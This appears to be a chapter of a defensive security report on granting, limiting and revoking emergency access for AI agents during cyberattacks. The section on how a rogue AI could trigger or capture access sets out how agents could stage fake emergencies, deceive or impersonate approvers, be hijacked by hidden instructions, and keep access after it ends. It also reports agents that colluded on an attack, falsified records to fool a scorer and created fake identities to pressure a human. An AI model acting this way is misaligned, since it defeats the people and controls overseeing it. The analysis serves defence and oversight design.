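An agent is often the first to notice that it needs more access. While reading one server's logs, it may find that an intruder moved to another server whose logs it can't open. Asking a person for access takes minutes, and fifty requests will wear that person out. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic permissions, which let an agent take extra access within limits set by its owner. One could treat emergency access as a larger allowance of the same kind.

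The best argument for letting an agent activate its own emergency access is not convenience but that some human approvers add little protection. A tired approver who knows only what the agent has told her may delay access without much benefit. However, the company can give her other evidence, which it can't do for an agent judging its own request.

If agents can activate their own access, a rogue AI can too. The earlier calculation assumed that a compromised agent opens prepared access one time in ten. With self-activation, it could do so every time. The expected loss would then be $1.1 million a year, slightly more than with standing access, because the company would have the same exposure and also pay for upkeep. Honest agents would cause problems too, because models in Yang and colleagues' tests often chose tools more powerful than they needed.

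*Sovereign Execution Broker* takes the opposite position and reserves emergency access for humans. Its theorem about the changes agents can make under their own certificates doesn't cover the emergency path. The paper argues that the path leaves the theorem intact because agents can't obtain the emergency credentials. That argument would fail if an agent could activate the path.

An agent can request emergency access without being able to grant it. Surapani and colleagues recommend separating the credential that shows which program is running from the authority to act. The agent always holds the credential, but the access system issues authority for a particular action only after checking the user, the policy and the requested call. They also note that no widely adopted vocabulary exists for stating the purpose a human approved in a form that servers can enforce. The approvers may agree to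 "investigate the stolen credentials," but the access system can check only the server names, time limits and operations that somebody derived from that phrase.

Agents can safely activate restrictions on themselves. An agent that finds suspicious instructions in its own input could give up its write access and raise an alarm without asking anyone. It shouldn't be able to restrict other agents this way, because a rogue AI could then disable the defenders.

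### The always/never dilemma

Governments faced a similar choice when they decided who could launch nuclear weapons. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) calls it the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be usable, even after a surprise attack, to deter an enemy, but they must never go off by accident or without authorization. Measures that help with one requirement can make the other harder to meet.

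One American response was to delegate authority in advance. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers) describes instructions under President Eisenhower's 1957 authorization, which allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances when there was no time for a presidential decision. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch.

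Delegating launch authority kept nuclear weapons usable if an attack killed the president or cut communications. It cost almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive a nuclear war. The president could also set narrow conditions and take control back once communications returned. But a commander with delegated authority had to hold everything needed for a launch, so no technical lock could stop him. He could also make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him. A responder who alone can activate emergency access on a Saturday night is in much the same position.

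Feaver and Geers think the case for delegation was much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles for use against bombers. These had to be fired quickly to work, and a mistaken firing over a country's own territory was less likely to start a war. But the delegated authority expanded beyond defense. Declassified papers describe plans for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended narrowing these plans in 1968. A company should expect similar growth in what its responders may activate alone. It can guard against this by setting the limit on each agent's permissions separately from the rule for who can activate emergency access.

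The Soviet "Dead Hand" system, a nuclear counterpart to automatic triggers, provided for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a strike. Feaver told the senators that removing people from the launch sequence had been technically possible for decades but would be foolhardy in the extreme. He favored spending money on ways to give decision-makers more time. For a company, this suggests automating actions that slow an intruder down, such as isolating a machine, and leaving people to decide on wider emergency access while the intruder is delayed.

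Feaver also warned of a paradox of control, in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that their commanders don't know about. For example, approvers who find a three-person quorum tiresome might leave their pieces of the key with one colleague over the holidays. That colleague could then activate emergency access alone.

The comparison fails in several respects. A nuclear detonation is irreversible, but the effects of cyberattacks and many defensive actions are often temporary. Feaver and Geers conclude that the dilemma doesn't apply to cyber conflict in the same way. A company can survive a few false or late activations, so it can look for a rule that works well on average. It can also learn from experience, because cyberattacks happen all the time.

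Attribution is harder in a cyberattack than in a missile attack, because a ballistic missile shows where it came from, while an intruder may stay anonymous for weeks or forever. Feaver and Geers argue that defenders can block an attack without knowing who is behind it, and that administrators already have the authority to do so on their own networks. They are right about blocking, but their argument is less reassuring when the defenders are AI agents that may run on the same model as the attacker. Such agents could have aims of their own, a problem nuclear planners faced with disloyal officers but not with the weapons themselves.

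Feaver and Geers also wrote that cyber operations usually move at human speed, with many steps at which defenders can notice and respond. The intruder at Hugging Face was much faster, so defenders now have less time than Feaver and Geers assumed. Their observation that the shortest time windows make some automation of defense inevitable has held up better.

### Matching approval to reversibility

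A company can set different activation rules for different agent actions. If someone can quickly undo an action, one person or a detector can decide to activate emergency access, because a false trigger does little harm and waiting may do a lot. Several people should agree before access is activated for an irreversible action.

| Action | Can somebody undo it? | Who activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating one machine from an approved list | Yes, within minutes | A detector or the responder on duty, with review afterwards |
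| Suspending a checked list of credentials | Yes, but staff may be locked out meanwhile | The responder on duty, or two of five if the list includes administrators |
| Reading every server's logs | Not once data has leaked | Two of five, using separate evidence |
| Destroying credentials, wiping servers | No | Three of five, and a human carries it out |

The agent does not activate anything in the table. A reversible action usually stops the intruder as quickly as an irreversible one. Suspending a credential shuts the intruder out as fast as destroying it does, and isolating a server is faster than wiping it. The responders can then take hours to find a third approver for the permanent step. Limits on how many machines or accounts an action can affect at once should apply to detectors as well as to agents.

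Reading the logs is the difficult case because it is both urgent and irreversible. Two of five approvals can be obtained in 99.3% of attacks, and the 4.2% false approval rate falls if the approvers check different evidence. Masking the logs and letting the agent write only to its findings folder reduce the harm of a mistake.

An organization may want to require fewer approvals if approvers don't answer. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* notes that some states may likewise change how they control nuclear weapons as a crisis unfolds. But a rule that drops from two approvals to one after half an hour gives an intruder a reason to cut the telephone lines and wait. Reducing the access along with the approvals is safer. If nobody else answers, the responder on duty could open only the logs of servers that already show signs of the intruder, and ask again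 for the rest when a second approver can be reached.

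## How a rogue AI could trigger or capture emergency access

The activation rules work only if the approvers can recognize a real emergency and the agents that receive access are working for the company. A rogue AI could stage an emergency, deceive the approvers, or impersonate them. It could already be one of the agents the company gives access to, or it could hijack one of them while that agent has access. It would also have reason to keep the access after the emergency ends.

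### Staging an emergency

An agent's everyday permissions often let it fake signs of an attack. An agent that triages alerts can raise the priority of a harmless one, and an agent that reads logs can report an intruder who isn't there. If the approvers believe the false alert or report, they activate the emergency access themselves, so the agent doesn't have to bypass any security controls.

Criminals have faked emergencies to get customer data from large technology companies. These companies usually require a warrant or subpoena before they give police a customer's data. But if police send an emergency data request, which states that someone's life is at risk, the company may respond without a court order. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that criminals were sending such requests from hacked police and government email accounts. In mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave out customers' addresses, phone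 numbers and IP addresses in response to forged requests, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022), which carries Bloomberg's reporting.

Discord, a messaging company, also answered a forged request, even though it had checked that the sender's police account was real. A criminal had taken over the account, and the check did not establish who was using it or whether anyone was in danger.

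Apple provided data in response to 93% of the 1,162 emergency requests it received in the second half of 2020. Meta provided at least some data for 77% of 21,700 requests in the first half of 2021. These rates suggest that a convincing forgery had a good chance of succeeding, though they don't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were presumably genuine. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B told Bloomberg that behind each mistake was "a person trying to do the right thing," and that quick answers had often saved lives.

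The problem continued after it was publicized. In 2024, the FBI again warned of hacked police accounts, according to Schneier on Security's *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests* (2024). The following year, Charter Communications gave an impostor a customer's name, home address and phone numbers within minutes, according to Jacobs's *Hackers are pretending to be cops*. Some companies now accept requests only through portals that vet police users and monitor for unusual behavior. TechSpot reports that the same criminals say they used compromised accounts to get requests through one such portal before it locked them out.

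The countermeasure is to require the independent evidence already recommended for a quorum. The technology companies struggled to get this because the United States alone has about 18,000 police organizations, and nobody can quickly confirm a request from an unfamiliar one. A company can get it more easily when deciding about its own agents, because the approver knows which engineer to call. The call may take ten minutes, or much longer if the engineer is asleep.

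The agent's own records don't count as independent evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records the investigators examined. All the cases they noticed were small tests meant to fool an automated scorer, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

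Independent evidence also fails if the rogue AI causes a real emergency, because every source will then confirm it. On July 4, heavy traffic from OpenAI's test agents caused an outage on the internal server that supplied them with software packages, which led to a security investigation. The agents don't seem to have intended this, and OpenAI responded by pausing some tests and replacing the server. A rogue AI gains nothing from an emergency if the response takes access away from it. If the company does widen access, it can open the logs one server at a time, as suggested earlier, so that damaging one server doesn't give the AI access to the logs of all of them. The responders then need a new approval each time the intruder spreads, which could cause several short delays in a fast attack.

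### Deceiving or impersonating the approvers

A rogue AI can also pressure the approvers directly. It might pose as a colleague, invent several people who all urge haste, or describe the requested access as narrower than it is.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in its August 2026 *Incident Report* that an agent had tried to deceive a stranger into approving malicious code. The agent's task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It tried to insert the code into a real open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

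AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in ten runs. Most of these actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it doesn't yet know when the agent understood that its targets were real. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often such deception would occur in a company, but they show that an agent can start it without being asked and adapt when it meets resistance.

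The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but he was reviewing a code change and could presumably take his time, which an approver can't do during an attack. AISI says that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier."

Approvers should therefore use a channel that the agents cannot reach. If agents can post in the company's chat system, a message there proves little about who sent it. Each approver could instead have a separate device that displays the request and signs the approval. A US bill that Senator Ron Wyden and others introduced in 2021 would have required digital signatures on certain court orders for a similar reason. A forger who controls only someone's email account can't sign with a key stored elsewhere.

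A signature doesn't help if the approver misunderstands what she is signing. The device should take its description of the servers, operations and time limit from the access system rather than from an agent, which could write a misleading summary. Approvers can also come under outside pressure. TechSpot reports that the group behind the Charter request claimed to be offering to remove a US deputy's personal data from the internet if he rented out his access. A quorum protects the company if one approver is pressured this way.

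The agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated on an improvised message board where anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent accidentally posed as another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Other agents then introduced digital signatures, and at least 19 published keys, but Wijk and colleagues found one agent that seemed to trust a signature without verifying it. People will probably also trust signatures without verifying them, so the emergency access system should check signatures itself and reject any request without enough valid ones.

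Another agent on the board announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. An approval rule that treats silence as consent has the same weakness, because a rogue AI can make its request when nobody is looking. Requiring an explicit yes adds a few minutes if the approvers carry their devices, but it can add an hour if one of them has left hers at the office.

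### Agents that are compromised before the emergency

In the third route, the emergency is real and the approvers judge it correctly, but the defending agents they give access to are already compromised. Improving the approval process won't prevent this unless someone also checks whether the agents are compromised.

The Hugging Face attack is the clearest evidence so far of many agents misbehaving together. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters switched off.

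The share of agents that went wrong depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so only a small fraction ever joined the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% took part in it. But those agents were far from a random sample of the model's copies, because OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat.

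The agents were also attacking software before they reached Hugging Face, because that was their assigned test. A defending agent would instead be told to protect software, and it could probably complete that task honestly. None of the 700 had been assigned to defend anything, so we can't use the incident to estimate r, the chance that defending agents are compromised when an attack is under way. If r were near 90%, even read-only emergency access would do more harm than good on the earlier figures.

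The speed at which the agents changed course should worry a company. The share taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours of one agent confirming a way to read Hugging Face's files. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 25 were acting partly because another agent had assigned them work or because the agents had divided the work among themselves. A company that tests one copy of a model alone may therefore learn little about how a hundred copies will behave once they can communicate.

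The agents also didn't report one another. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. The investigators describe one that refused to take part and another that avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A company should give agents a simple way to alert a responder, since this wouldn't slow the defense during an attack, but it can't assume that the copies that haven't gone rogue will use it.

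The investigators came close to using a suspect model for defense. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the models that had taken part. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have caught it. It also made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An emergency agent with that habit might describe an intruder's actions as routine maintenance even if the emergency agent had no hostile aim.

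AISI's tests support the earlier advice to prepare another developer's model for defense. AISI counted unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs by five other models. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Switching to another developer's model lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since models from two developers misbehaved. Switching adds no delay if the company has already prepared the other model, but running two models and comparing their findings takes time because somebody has to resolve the disagreements.

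The company can also prevent its defending agents from exchanging messages, but they would then lose the benefits of cooperation. The agents in the attack achieved things together that they probably couldn't have achieved alone. Defenders might need to cooperate too, for example when one agent finds a stolen token in a log and needs another to look for it elsewhere. A small program could pass on such tokens in a fixed format, with no room for free text. It would be slower than open conversation and couldn't pass on a clue that nobody had provided a format for.

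### Hijacking a defender that holds the access

An agent that was trustworthy when it received emergency access may be compromised later, because its work involves reading text written by attackers. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute tested this by asking coding agents to check untrusted open-source code for security problems, one of the most advertised defensive uses of such agents. Instructions hidden in the material led the agents to run an attacker's code on their user's machine.

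According to The Hacker News (2026), the tests covered Anthropic's Claude Code with three models and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products were in a mode where a classifier approves commands it judges safe and stops only for those it considers risky. The study is a proof of concept that shows the attack can work, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed in ordinary use. Because the attack worked on both developers' products, switching models protects less against hijacking than against faults in training.

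AI Now advises organizations not to use AI agents for cyber defense. It argues that current models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, and that people who must approve many actions under time pressure stop paying attention. Its advice also covers agents that only produce findings, if those findings inform security decisions, so it would rule out the coding agent's search of the logs.

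The argument is strong for agents that can run commands or change systems, but weaker for an agent that can only read logs and write a report. If intruders hijack such an agent, it may accuse the wrong account, but a responder can look up the log entries it cites. Omissions are harder to detect. Responders can check whether the report includes a few traces they already know about, or have a second agent read the same logs. If they have no time for either, they should treat "nothing found" as no information, which leaves them no worse off than if nobody had read the logs.

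An attacker can also persuade an agent that it has authority it lacks. IT Brew's *How can IT pros keep agents from going rogue?* reports that researchers at the security company Darktrace tampered with the software around an agent and made it believe it was taking part in an authorized security exercise. A declared emergency would work equally well as a pretext. Phil Harris, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said that the attacker first needs access to the data being altered and that enforcement must be "very separate from the AI itself." If a company follows this advice, an agent won't gain access by wrongly believing there is an emergency.

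A trusted defensive tool can be valuable to an intruder, as an attack involving ordinary software has already shown. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds product that organizations used to monitor and manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed a tampered update. The updates carried SolarWinds's genuine signature, so checking the signature didn't help, just as checking the police account hadn't helped Discord. The intruders then broke further into a much smaller number of customers. Orion was useful to them because customers had already given it the wide access it needed to do its job.

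An agent that can reach every server during an emergency is the same kind of management tool as Orion. Intruders who control it don't have to deceive the approvers, because they can wait for them to activate the access. This gives them less opportunity than Orion, which ran all year, but they can choose when to start the attack that makes the company activate the access.

The main countermeasure is the separation of rights already described, in which the agent that reads the intruder's text can't change anything. That agent can also run without an internet connection, so that a hijacked copy can't send the logs out. But if a human takes 15 minutes to check each list of credentials before a script suspends them, the intruder can keep using them during that time. A program could check the list in seconds against fixed rules, such as a maximum of ten accounts and no administrators, but a hijacked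 agent could still list the accounts of ten ordinary employees.

### Keeping access afterwards

A rogue AI that has emergency access for two hours may try to keep it longer. It could copy a credential, create an account, change a permission or leave information for another agent to use. It could also keep reporting signs of an intruder so that the company never declares the emergency over.

In AISI's tests, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found and used them. The agents had no shared memory, but anything one could write and another could read served the same purpose.

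OpenAI's attempt to clean up before the Hugging Face attack had a similar weakness. On July 6, it replaced the package server with a fresh copy, which erased the messages that agents had been leaving there. New test runs began the following evening, and about 20 hours later some agents were exchanging messages through the server again. They could do this because the new server still let agents write names that others could read. By July 13, agents had also regained administrator access to the server, though Wijk and colleagues don't know what, if anything, the agents did with it. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI started revoking the affected credentials on July 19.

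Stopping an agent may not stop its project either. The agent that started the main message board later gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, which then coordinated hundreds of agents. A company that ends an emergency session should therefore assume that anything the agent wrote could influence agents that read it later.

The best protection is to keep the credential in the gateway that checks the agent's calls, so the agent can't copy it. The emergency role shouldn't be able to create accounts or change permissions, and other agents shouldn't read the folder where the agent saves its findings until somebody has checked it. These limits hardly slow a log search, although the check delays any agent that needs the findings.

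Automatic expiry adds further delay. If access lasts two hours and the response takes a day, the responders need eleven renewals, and missing one stops the search. They can avoid most interruptions by requesting each renewal half an hour before access expires. The approvers should require new evidence each time, from a source other than the agents that hold the access. Otherwise, a rogue AI could prolong the emergency just by continuing to raise alarms.

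### What the countermeasures are worth

With the earlier invented figures, including a 5% annual chance of an attack, each hour of delay that a check adds costs an expected $25,000 a year. A ten-minute phone call therefore costs about $4,200 a year.

Suppose better evidence and a separate approval channel halve the chance that a compromised agent opens the emergency access, from 10% to 5%. In millions of dollars, this saves

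0.01 × (100 − 5) × 0.05 = 0.0475

or $47,500 a year, which makes the checks worthwhile if they add less than about 1.9 hours. With read-only access, which cuts the loss from 100 to 30, the saving falls to $12,500 and the checks are worth only half an hour. A company with a low ceiling can therefore afford quicker approvals.

Using a different model reduces r. With read-only access, lowering r from 10% to 5% saves

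0.05 × (30 − 5) × 0.05 = 0.0625

or $62,500 a year, and costs no time during the attack. That is five times as much as the better checks save under the same ceiling, because in this example an attack is five times as likely as a compromised agent in an ordinary year. These amounts depend on the invented figures, and nobody has measured how much a different model reduces r. Still, companies that spend all their effort on the approval process are probably neglecting the larger risk.

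The ceiling deserves the most attention because it limits the damage by every route, including those nobody has thought of. It doesn't slow responders while their work stays below it. When they need something above it, a human has to do the work, which could take hours.

Responders will then want permission to make a one-time exception and lift the ceiling. If the company allows this, the ceiling becomes another activation rule, which a rogue AI could also get past by staging an emergency or deceiving an approver. Changes to the ceiling should therefore go through the company's ordinary review and take effect only when no emergency is under way. This will occasionally leave agents idle when they could have helped, but it gives the company one limit that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment during an attack.

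### The objection that a capable AI would win anyway

These countermeasures depend on the rogue AI being less capable than the people and software opposing it. A sufficiently capable AI could forge the independent evidence, reach the separate channel, hijack the second model and find a mistake in the ceiling. On this view, the company should not prepare emergency access at all, because doing so only gives the most dangerous intruder more access to capture.

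Recent incidents partly support the objection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often reasoned about how to get around automated security checks. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. A company could make the same mistake if it tests its emergency access against current agents and does not retest it soon enough as agents improve.

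But removing emergency access also creates a risk, because attacks will still happen and responders without prepared access will improvise it. A rogue AI that could defeat a careful procedure would have little trouble with a hasty one. It could also target human administrators' accounts, which exist whether or not the company prepares emergency access for its agents.

The earlier figures can test the objection at its strongest. Suppose a compromised agent always succeeds in opening the emergency access. If the access is broad, the expected loss is the same $1.1 million a year as with self-activation, well above the $650,000 for improvising, and the objection is right. If the access is read-only and the ceiling holds, the expected loss is

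0.01 × 30 + 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.425

or $425,000. Preparing is then still better than improvising, as long as r stays below 18%. So a company doesn't have to believe that its approvers can outwit a very capable AI. It has to believe that its ceiling will hold.

A ceiling on emergency access that consists of a rule in the access system fails if the AI takes over that system. The company could instead copy the logs to separate machines, where the agent would read them, through a one-way link, a device that physically carries data in only one direction. Even if the agent took complete control of those machines, it would have no connection through which to change a server or send the logs out. The copying adds a short delay, and the company has to install the link before an attack. Responders still need to see the agent's findings, on a screen or on paper, so a rogue AI behind the link could do harm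 only by persuading a person to act on a false report.

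## Using emergency access, ending it and testing it

Once the approvers activate emergency access, the responders have to use it without adding to the damage, switch it off, and check that it is off. They should practice all of this beforehand.

### The order of actions

A company can write the procedure as a runbook, a list of steps for whoever is on duty. According to AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, a runbook should cover what triggers it, which credentials it needs, whom to call, how long the work should take and when to return to normal. AWS wrote this for a different emergency, in which agents fail and people take over their work. It considers the most dangerous mistake to be keeping the runbook on a system that the emergency takes down. That mistake would be just as harmful here, so on-call staff need an offline copy.

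Before the coding agent reads anything, a script removes its write access to the repository. The script also saves a snapshot of the company's accounts, keys, permissions, scheduled jobs, network rules and running agents. The responders will need this snapshot when they end the emergency access.

The agent then reads the server logs, starting with the servers that show signs of the intruder. It lists stolen credentials and affected machines, with the log entries that support each one. A responder checks those entries before anyone acts on the list.

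The next step is reversible containment, in which scripts suspend the credentials and isolate the machines. They start with one of each so that the responders can see whether anything else stops working. Destroying credentials and wiping servers come last and need fresh approval, because the approvers had agreed only to a search and knew less at the time. The responders should copy a server's disk before wiping it, or they will lose the evidence.

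The intruder can keep working while the agent reads, but suspending one credential right away may warn an intruder who holds others that nobody has found. Secrecy probably helps less against an AI intruder that already tries every path it can find. If the responders know that a credential is stolen and the intruder is doing damage with it, they should suspend it immediately and let the agent continue reading.

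### The CrowdStrike outage

Responders should start with one machine because privileged defensive software can cause a disaster without any attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting and blocking attacks, and computers around the world crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected Windows devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of the total. This small share still caused wide disruption because many large organizations used Falcon.

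Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one fault can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. The first rules of this type accepted anything as the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. One of the two rules that CrowdStrike released on July 19 required a particular value for that input. When the software tried to check that value, it read past the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

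CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because they also accepted anything as the 21st input. Its validation program assumed that all 21 would be present. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* says that the company released the new rules partly because it trusted that program and partly because four earlier rules had worked. But none of the four had used the 21st input, so their success was no evidence that a rule using it would work.

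CrowdStrike also hadn't released the rules in stages. If it had sent them first to one in a thousand of the affected machines, and somebody had noticed the crashes before the next stage, about 8,500 machines would have crashed. By July 29, the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online was back to about 99% of its level the week before the update.

CrowdStrike now checks the number of inputs and tests every new rule before release. It releases rules to successively larger groups, waiting between releases, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also hired two outside firms to review the software. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft requires its security partners to release updates gradually, monitor the effects and test their response to incidents. Microsoft also announced a preview of a way to run security products outside the kernel,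 although CRN reported in *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that vendors didn't have to use it. Microsoft now offers remote repair for machines that can't start.

CrowdStrike classed the faulty rules as configuration data, not code. The list that a responder gives to an isolation script is also data, and a bad list can disconnect the company even if the script is well tested. Responders should therefore isolate the machines on every list in stages. Isolating ten machines in groups of one, three and six, with five minutes between groups, adds ten minutes. That is an acceptable delay unless the intruder is already destroying data on all ten.

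### Expiry and renewal

Emergency access should end automatically unless somebody extends it. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, the system issues a signed emergency token that specifies what its holder may see and when the permission ends. The program that controls access to the records enforces both limits, so nobody has to remember to end the access manually.

A signed token can be hard to revoke early because a server that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires. If responders revoke a two-hour token after 30 minutes, a copy of it could still work for another 90 minutes.

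The company can avoid most of this by using two time limits. The approvers grant access for two hours, but the gateway that checks the agent's calls uses ten-minute tokens and replaces them while the grant is active. When the responders end the grant, the gateway rejects the agent's next call, and any copied token stops working within ten minutes. The drawback is that the search soon stops if the gateway can't get new tokens.

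Renewals can narrow the access as the work proceeds. If the agent has finished with 60 of 100 servers, the request for another two hours should cover only the remaining 40.

When a permission expires, the changes made under it should stay in place. If suspended credentials started working again when the responders' access expired, the intruder could regain access just by waiting. A person should decide when to restore each credential and reconnect each machine. A script that reaches its time limit partway through a list of accounts should finish the current account, record its position and stop.

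### The log and the person who can stop the agents

The gateway should write the log, because an agent that writes its own can leave things out. Each entry should record which copy of the agent made the call, who approved it, what the agent asked for and what it received. The log should also include refused calls. Rittenhouse and Johnson, whose guidance Help Net Security summarizes, want every prompt, tool call and response kept in storage that nobody can alter.

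The company can also make tampering easier to detect by numbering the entries and giving each one a fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the previous entry. If somebody changes or removes an entry, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches. This doesn't protect the end of the log, so a separate system should save a copy of the latest fingerprint every minute or so.

One named person, with a deputy, should watch the agents and have the power to stop them. That person shouldn't be the responder waiting for the results, who has a reason to let the agents continue. Stopping them shouldn't need a quorum, since a mistaken stop only causes a delay.

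Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend that the company contain an agent in four ways at once: revoke its credentials and suspend its sessions; block its outgoing network traffic; disable its tools and freeze its state; and restrict its access to data while recording more of what it does. Freezing the agent is better than deleting it because investigators may need to examine it later.

They also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. A company should record at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before tuning the rules that detect unusual behavior. An agent that has emergency access for a few hours a year will never build up such a record, so its circuit breaker needs fixed limits. For example, it could stop the agent the first time it tries to write outside its findings folder.

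### Why ending access is harder than granting it

Granting emergency access can take a single change in one system, but ending it requires responders to find everything created or copied while the access was open, some of which may not be under the agent's name.

This can happen even if no AI is trying to keep its access. Suppose the coding agent's role mistakenly allows it to schedule jobs, and the agent schedules an hourly search for the stolen token. The job runs under the log store's own account, so it continues after the agent's access expires. A sub-agent may also have its own token. A responder in a hurry may have pasted a key into a chat message or created an account for a helper from another team.

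The responders should stop the agents and sub-agents first, then the scheduled jobs, and then revoke the tokens, keys and accounts, because an agent or job that is still running may obtain new credentials. Revocation doesn't remove what an agent has already read, so the company should also close the session, keep a copy only for investigators, and replace any working secrets that the agent saw.

Organizations already struggle to end people's access. Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, examined four hospital trusts in 2014 in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. People lost access to patient records when the trusts stopped paying them, but no trust had a routine for ending access when an employee moved to another department. Some staff had access they didn't know about. An AI agent isn't on the payroll, so a company can't rely on payroll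 changes to end its access.

### Proving that everyday permissions are restored

Somebody who didn't take part in the response should check that the emergency access has ended. The checklist could be:

- No emergency agent, or sub-agent that one started, is still running.
- Nobody holds the emergency role, and servers refuse a test request made with each old token.
- Every account, key, permission and scheduled job that is new since the snapshot has an owner who can explain it. The company has removed the rest.
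- The company has replaced any sealed credential that the responders opened and any split key that they rebuilt.
- The hosted model's reduced refusals are off for the project, and the self-hosted model is off.
- The coding agent can't read another server's logs, but it can write to its repository again.
- A named person has decided what to do about each isolated machine and suspended credential.
- A test activation still alerts the security team.

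The tests matter as much as the settings, because the access system may list a token as revoked while a server that cached an earlier check still accepts it. The coding agent also needs its write access back, or its owner may give it broader access so it can resume work.

The intruder may have created accounts before the responders took the snapshot, and comparing the system only with that snapshot would make those accounts look normal. The company should also compare the system with a copy from before the first sign of the intruder, if it has one. After a large rebuild like Hugging Face's, so much will have changed that it may be easier to start from the written everyday permissions and add back only what they allow.

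### When emergency access becomes routine

After the access ends, somebody has to review how the agents and responders used it. That can be hard, as in the Norwegian hospitals where staff used emergency access for routine work. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) analyzed the access logs of the hospitals' record system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*.

At the hospitals in central Norway, each user had a basic set of rights and could extend them temporarily through a step called actualization, which an administrator could review afterwards. Staff used actualization more than 295,000 times in one month. About 43% of the 12,258 users did so at least once, and they opened about 54% of 99,352 patients' records this way. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives similar rounded figures, but seems to mistakenly report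 the total number of users as the number who used actualization.

On average, each person who used the exception did so about 56 times that month. Reviewing the month's log at one minute per use would take about 4,900 hours, or the full-time work of more than 30 people for a month. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that staff used the mechanism too often for it to count as an exception. They also found that auditing for misuse wasn't feasible, because the log was so large and many recorded reasons were standard phrases or uninformative. But the useful reasons suggested how the hospital could meet the same needs without exceptions.

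Much the same weaknesses remained in 2014. Riksrevisjonen found that the record systems at all four trusts accepted any word or character as a reason for access. Extended access lasted one hour at Oslo University Hospital but 24 hours at the University Hospital of North Norway, where one employee's use also opened the record to other staff. The Oslo hospital logged more than 100 million record views a year. The North Norway hospital checked its logs 45 times in three years. All four trusts admitted their checks weren't suitable for detecting snooping.

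The trust in Bergen did review one part of its log every month, which covered a separate emergency right that usually only doctors held. That suggests keeping real emergencies separate from everyday exceptions, so that there are few enough records for somebody to read. Norway's *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires staff to document their reasons for such access and the organization to follow up each use as a nonconformity, a departure from normal procedure that must be investigated. A company can easily do this if it activates emergency access twice a year, but if it does so twice a week, it should investigate why its everyday permissions don't meet the need.

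A single activation can still produce far more log entries than anyone can read, because an agent makes so many calls. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) proposes software that finds explanations for routine accesses, so that people examine only the rest. Its example is the University of Michigan Health System, which collected over 4 million log records in one week. The software could treat a search by the coding agent as explained if the token is on the approved list and the server is approved. A rogue AI could use such searches to read other data that they return, so the software should also check what each search returned.

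### A drill with target times

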